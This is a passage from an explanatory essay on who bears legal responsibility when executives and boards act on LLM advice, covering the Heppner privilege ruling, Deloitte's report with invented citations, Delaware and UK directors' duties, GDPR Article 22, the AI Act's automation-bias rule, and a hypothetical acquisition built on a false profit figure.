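The ruling doesn't mean that using AI always destroys privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators who say it does have overstated the ruling, because Rakoff applied the same principles courts use for other technologies. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* suggests that AI work may be protected if a lawyer actually directs it. That argument rests on *Kovel*, an older case that extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer advise a client. Labeling the work afterwards as done for a lawyer won't be enough.

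AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that did protect AI-assisted work product. Trial court rulings don't bind other courts, so the law could still develop in either direction. A business account that promises confidentiality might overcome one of Rakoff's objections, but it wouldn't show that a lawyer directed the use of the AI.

For now, an executive should assume that the other side may read her chats. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' own use of AI may not be privileged if it doesn't involve legal advice from counsel. If she asks the company's lawyer how to get out of a contract, their conversation will usually be privileged, but it probably won't be if she asks a chatbot on her own. Privilege matters much less for the sales director's forecast, because her conversations with the planner wouldn't have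 been privileged either.

These rulings may lead companies to put sensitive AI use under their lawyers' direction or to delete chats sooner. Both can be legitimate, but they would leave courts with less evidence of how leaders reached their decisions. A board can still insist on seeing an executive's chats, whether or not an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain them.

### A report under a consultant's name

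In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australian officials a report without telling them that an LLM had helped to produce it. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that didn't exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

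Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund part of its fee. The new version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Officials who don't know that an LLM helped write a report can't consider that when deciding how far to trust it. They may also trust it more because of the consultancy's name, much as the German bank's customers did when a banker was involved.

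Deloitte could at least answer for the errors, since it had a contract, a fee to return and a reputation to lose. But an outsider found them, and false references are unusually easy to prove. If an LLM had contributed a weak argument about welfare policy with real references, readers might have taken it for the consultants' professional judgment. There is no evidence that the errors led officials to a worse decision, but the case does show that a client who wants to know how much of a report came from human experts has to ask, preferably before signing the contract.

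### Why public cases are a poor sample

We can learn very little from lawsuits and refunds about how often LLM advice goes wrong. Suppose 10,000 executives ask an LLM whether they can break an inconvenient contract. It persuades 9,000 of them not to, the other 1,000 go ahead, and 50 of those end up in court. Court records would include those 50 but none of the 9,000 who kept their contracts, so a tool that prevented thousands of breaches could look as if it mainly caused them.

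Public cases can also leave out failures. In the same example, 950 executives broke a contract and no court case followed, perhaps because the other side settled or couldn't afford to sue. Good deals that companies rejected on an LLM's advice don't appear in public cases either. Many disputes settle before a judge describes the evidence, as the second phase of the Krafton case did.

Even when a case reaches trial, the AI's role may stay hidden. ChatGPT's role in Kim's case became known because he repeated its answers to his colleagues in writing. If an executive followed the same advice without mentioning its source and deleted the chats, the court record might present the plan as the executive's own idea.

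## What law requires of leaders who rely on AI advice

The Krafton ruling did not decide whether a chief executive may rely on a chatbot. That question could arise if shareholders or regulators tried to hold a leader personally liable for a bad decision. Most of the rules they would use predate LLMs and were written for advice from people.

### Delaware's business judgment rule

About two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, describes two duties their directors owe. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put shareholders' interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of all the important information reasonably available before they make a decision.

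Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors met these duties and don't second-guess a decision just because it turned out badly. Shareholders who accuse a board of carelessness have to show gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake. The rule is therefore a lenient form of process accountability.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk by the chief executive but hadn't read the agreement or asked how he arrived at the price. Delaware then let companies waive damages against directors for careless decisions made in good faith, and most large companies have done so.

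Those directors could have used an LLM to learn a good deal about the agreement in two hours. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that directors who can query documents directly depend less on how managers present them. But directors who use AI this way also need to know something about its limits. If an LLM's summary left out an important clause, a board that never opened the agreement would be in much the same position as Trans Union's.

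### Whether an LLM counts as an advisor

Directors get further protection from Delaware's company law. Under subsection (e) of *§ 141. Board of directors*, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records, or on information that officers, employees or board committees present to the company. They can also rely on "any other person", such as a banker, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expertise.

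An LLM is not an officer, an employee or a committee. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, argues that it isn't a "person" either, so a board has to rely on the people who use and check the AI. The same statute requires every director to be a "natural person", while section 141(e) says only "person", which leaves room for a consulting firm or an investment bank but not obviously for software.

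A board might reply that the LLM's provider is a legal person and that the company chose it carefully. This argument seems weak, because a provider that sells access to a general chatbot hasn't offered an expert opinion on what a particular company is worth. Arguing that the board relied on company records is more promising, though Goodwin says an AI tool's raw output isn't naturally a corporate record because it isn't subject to the controls that make such records reliable. A company would have a better case if it ran an LLM over its own accounts, checked the result and filed it.

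Goodwin's broader objection is that the law protects reliance on people, such as a banker valuing a company, because they have professional duties when they give advice, and an LLM has no such duties.

The law is less clear when the banker used an LLM herself, a question Mojica raises but doesn't settle. The statute's wording favours the board because it doesn't specify how an expert must reach an opinion, and bankers have long used spreadsheets that someone else built. If the banker checked the LLM's work and adopted it as her own, section 141(e) should apply.

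Suppose instead that the banker forwarded the LLM's valuation without reading it. Directors who knew this could hardly claim to be relying on her expertise. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), Delaware protects good-faith reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. Directors who didn't know would probably still be protected, because the protection depends on what they believed about her review. This creates a poor incentive, since a director who asks how she produced the report may learn something that removes the protection. However, a board that deliberately avoided the question would have trouble showing good faith.

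Section 141(e) covers only board directors. A chief executive who sits on the board can invoke it for her votes there but not for her decisions as an executive, and a sales director who isn't on the board can't invoke it at all.

A director who loses this protection by relying on a chatbot still has the business judgment rule, and shareholders would still have to prove gross negligence to hold the director liable. Whether an LLM is a "person" therefore matters less than the amount of legal writing on it suggests. It matters most when a board has little else to show that it informed itself.

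Mojica wants Delaware's legislators to say how directors' duties apply to AI, but they haven't done so. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), that year's amendments changed three other sections.

### The duty to monitor

Directors must also monitor the company between decisions, an obligation lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* quotes the court's test, under which only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the lack of good faith needed for liability. One false figure in one report would almost never meet that test. A board that spent two years reading unchecked LLM summaries of safety complaints might face a greater risk of liability.

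The Caremark duty also covers senior executives, under a 2023 McDonald's ruling that Saviano, Hack and Okonkwo cite in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors can be liable for failing to monitor even when the company has waived damages for carelessness.

Directors have to make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise the systems they use for monitoring, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). They don't have to understand how a model works. Mojica thinks this standard is too weak. She imagines a board whose AI system catches only 40% of illegal kickbacks. The directors might escape liability because they had a system, even though it missed most of the kickbacks.

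Nobody knows how a court would treat that board. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that by May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk.

### Independent judgment in the United Kingdom

British law comes closer to regulating how much weight a director gives to advice. Under section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director "must exercise independent judgment". According to the Act's official notes, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise, unless the company's constitution allows it.

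*Oscars 2026*, a guide by the law firm RPC, says directors can still rely on advice provided they use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it. A director could therefore adopt an LLM's forecast entirely (a weight of 1) and comply if she had considered why it deserved that weight, while another who gave it a weight of 0.3 out of habit might not have exercised much judgment.

A director who approved whatever an LLM recommended probably couldn't defend herself by arguing that it has no will to which she could subordinate her own, since section 173 requires her to exercise her own judgment whoever or whatever advises her. The separate duty in section 174, to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, would often be easier to enforce. It sets a minimum standard for every director and a higher one for those with relevant expertise, so a finance director has less excuse than her colleagues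 for missing a mistake in the accounts.

Banks, insurers and many other financial firms are also subject to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, a regulator can act against that manager personally, provided it shows that the manager didn't take the steps someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take. A bank's head of lending couldn't defend a policy by saying that an LLM had approved it, because the regulator would ask what they did to test it. The regime largely solves the problem of unclear ownership that executives reported to the Conference Board, but only in finance.

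### When a score becomes a decision

European data protection law goes further and makes the influence of automated advice a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain automated decisions about individuals. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, it applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

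In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the scores to lenders. Although a bank then decided whether to lend and SCHUFA appeared only to advise it, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case*.

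The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it (wording as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise, a rejected customer might have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank that refused the loan didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

The Court didn't say how much weight counts as strong, and counting how often a manager's decisions match an LLM's advice can overstate its influence. Suppose a manager lists 50 of 200 employees to dismiss, and 48 of them are also among the 50 that an LLM then ranks lowest. If she dismisses 49 of the LLM's 50 plus one other, she seems to have followed it almost completely, but it changed only one of her choices. Without her earlier list, nobody could tell whether she had agreed independently or copied the LLM.

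The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another. When a company uses an LLM internally, a court would have to decide whether the manager's own decision was based solely on automated processing, and it might or might not apply the ruling's "draws strongly" test.

Article 22 could also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the EU still hadn't adopted the GDPR amendments at the start of July 2026.

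### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables reviewers to understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. The text specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on.

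Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provider is the right party to carry this duty. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the company that uses the system controls the workload, training and working conditions that also cause automation bias. A provider can warn an analyst who approves 200 contract summaries a day, but only the analyst's employer can reduce that number. Another article requires employers to assign competent, trained people with the necessary authority and support, though it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles together make employers responsible for the causes they control.

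They also worry that providers will treat the duty as only a requirement to display a notice. The measures could also have too strong an effect and lead reviewers to reject good advice.

Automation bias would be difficult to prove. A single bad decision is rarely enough, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps. A log of approvals eight seconds apart would probably be stronger evidence than any single error.

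Sometimes people can't agree on what the error was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system that invites four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to that threshold. If she lets the result stand, it isn't clear whether she trusted the system too much or used her judgment properly.

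No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission proposed in 2025, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A company that buys a recruitment tool in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could go years without having to comply with Article 14.

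The same regulation softened a duty that already applied to ordinary chatbots. Companies now have to take measures to support AI knowledge among staff who work with it, whereas before they had to ensure that those staff knew enough.

### Decisions outside the European rules

The sensitive areas include employment, education and credit (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most of what executives ask LLMs about falls outside them, and Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals.

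| Decision made with an LLM's advice | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| How many garden sets to build | No | No |
| Whether to buy a competitor | No | No |
| Whether to close a plant | Probably not | Probably not |
| Which employees to dismiss | If the decision is solely automated | From December 2027 |
| Whether to lend to a customer | If the decision is solely automated | From December 2027 |

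The last two entries under Article 14 are written for systems that the provider sells for that purpose. An executive who pastes staff appraisals into a general chatbot and asks whom to dismiss may be using it in a way its provider never intended. Under the AI Act, her company can then count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

The European rules thus protect people from automated decisions about them. They do little for shareholders whose chief executive followed bad advice on a merger, or for workers who lose their jobs when the company closes their plant because of an LLM's wrong demand forecast. Company law covers those decisions, and it primarily protects the company and its shareholders.

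### One false figure in an acquisition

Suppose the garden furniture company wants to buy a maker of patio heaters. Its finance director asks an LLM to draft the analysis, edits a few paragraphs and presents it to the board as her own. The analysis recommends paying $60 million, or 7.5 times an annual profit of $8 million, a figure the LLM took from an old sales presentation. The audited accounts, in an appendix to the board's papers, show a profit of $5 million, which would justify only $37.5 million at the same multiple. The board discusses the deal for 40 minutes and approves it.

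If the company is a Delaware corporation, the directors are fairly safe, because an officer presented the analysis to them, as section 141(e) describes. Shareholders would argue that the directors had the correct figure in front of them. The directors would answer that they employ a finance director to read the accounts, and they would probably win unless they knew she hadn't checked.

The finance director is more exposed. Section 141(e) doesn't protect her, and although Delaware lets companies waive some damages against officers, the waiver can't cover claims that belong to the company, such as one over the $22.5 million overpayment. Shareholders suing on the company's behalf would still have to show gross negligence, but her failure to compare the profit with the accounts would weaken her defence. Mojica criticises Delaware for having no clear way to divide responsibility among the board,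 managers, vendors and designers when AI advice goes wrong. The LLM's provider would most likely cite its contract in its defence.

The result changes if a director got the $8 million figure from a chatbot on his phone and gave it to his colleagues during the meeting. No officer presented the figure, and nobody chose the director as an expert on patio heaters. The board would have to defend its decision under the business judgment rule alone.

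A British court would ask whether each director had made up their own mind and taken reasonable care. Directors who had considered the recommendation properly wouldn't breach section 173 by following it, even though it contained a false figure. Under section 174, the finance director would again be most at risk, assuming she sits on the board. If the company were a bank and the mistake led it to break a regulatory requirement, a regulator could also look up which senior manager was responsible for the analysis.

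If a company in the EU made the purchase, neither Article 22 nor Article 14 would apply, and its directors would answer under national company law. Both articles could apply a month later if the new owner asked an LLM to choose which of the heater company's staff to keep.

### What the records would have to show

Shareholders in a Delaware company can demand to inspect some of its records before they sue. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes the board's records as the main evidence for both the shareholders' case and the company's defense. For the acquisition, the most useful record would be a list of the figures that determined the price, with the source of each and the name of the person who checked it. Minutes recording a director's question about the profit and the answer would also help, as would any sign that the discussion changed the price or the terms.

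The company would have trouble producing such a list here, because anyone who had traced the $8 million to its source would have found the mistake. It could more easily show that an officer presented a professional-looking report and that the board relied on her, which is enough under Section 141(e).

Goodwin recommends short approved minutes and no word-for-word transcripts, because two accounts of a meeting invite arguments over which is right, and directors may speak less freely if software records everything. Kumayama, Nijjar and Parker warn in *Do's and Don'ts of Using AI* (2025) that directors' prompts could also end up in court. These are good reasons for caution, but minutes that say "the board discussed the analysis" don't show whether the directors spent 40 minutes on the profit figure or on the name of the merged company. Keeping the source list in the board papers would preserve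 evidence of checking without recording anyone's remarks.

### A signature or a review

Several lawyers think the existing duties are sufficient. Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) advises companies to apply current responsibilities to the new tools, since the goal may not be to create new obligations. On the duty to monitor, Oxford Law Blogs says courts ask whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise a system, which doesn't require the courts to evaluate the algorithm. A rule about LLMs could be out of date within a year, while a duty to inform oneself applies to any source. Stricter liability might also lead boards to avoid useful tools or to commission expensive reports mainly for protection.

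Putting an AI specialist on every board may not help either. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) summarises a memo's argument that other directors might defer to the specialist and make less effort to learn about AI themselves.

The objection to the existing duties is that they depend too little on whether anyone checked the advice. When the finance director signed an LLM's draft, it became information from an officer but was no more accurate than before. A director who spent a weekend testing the same draft with his own LLM would have learned more, but section 141(e) wouldn't protect his reliance on its output. Mojica's hypothetical board gets credit for a monitoring system that misses most kickbacks, and a provider may be able to satisfy Article 14 with a warning.

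All these rules depend on a reviewer who has the time and skill to find mistakes and is willing to act on them, and experiments on human review give little reason to assume one. Few companies could currently show much about how their directors use AI, either. In a June 2026 survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 54% said their company had no guidance on such use. Only 6% had a formal policy specific to the board, according to Thompson Coburn. Diligent, whose research institute helped run the survey, sells software to boards, but a slanted question would not easily explain such a large gap between use and guidance.

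On balance, existing legal duties make it reasonably clear who answers for a bad decision, but they are much less effective at getting someone to check the advice beforehand. New liability might not fix that, because companies could respond by collecting more signatures rather than checking the advice.

Better evidence that reviewers check AI advice would help. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that standardised tests for automation bias might one day make it cheaper to assess reviewers. A company could start with a simpler test, by planting ten false figures in draft analyses over a year and counting how many its reviewers catch. Catching nine would be good evidence that they check what they approve, but a record showing they caught only two could be used by shareholders against the company in court. A company's lawyers might advise against the test for that reason.
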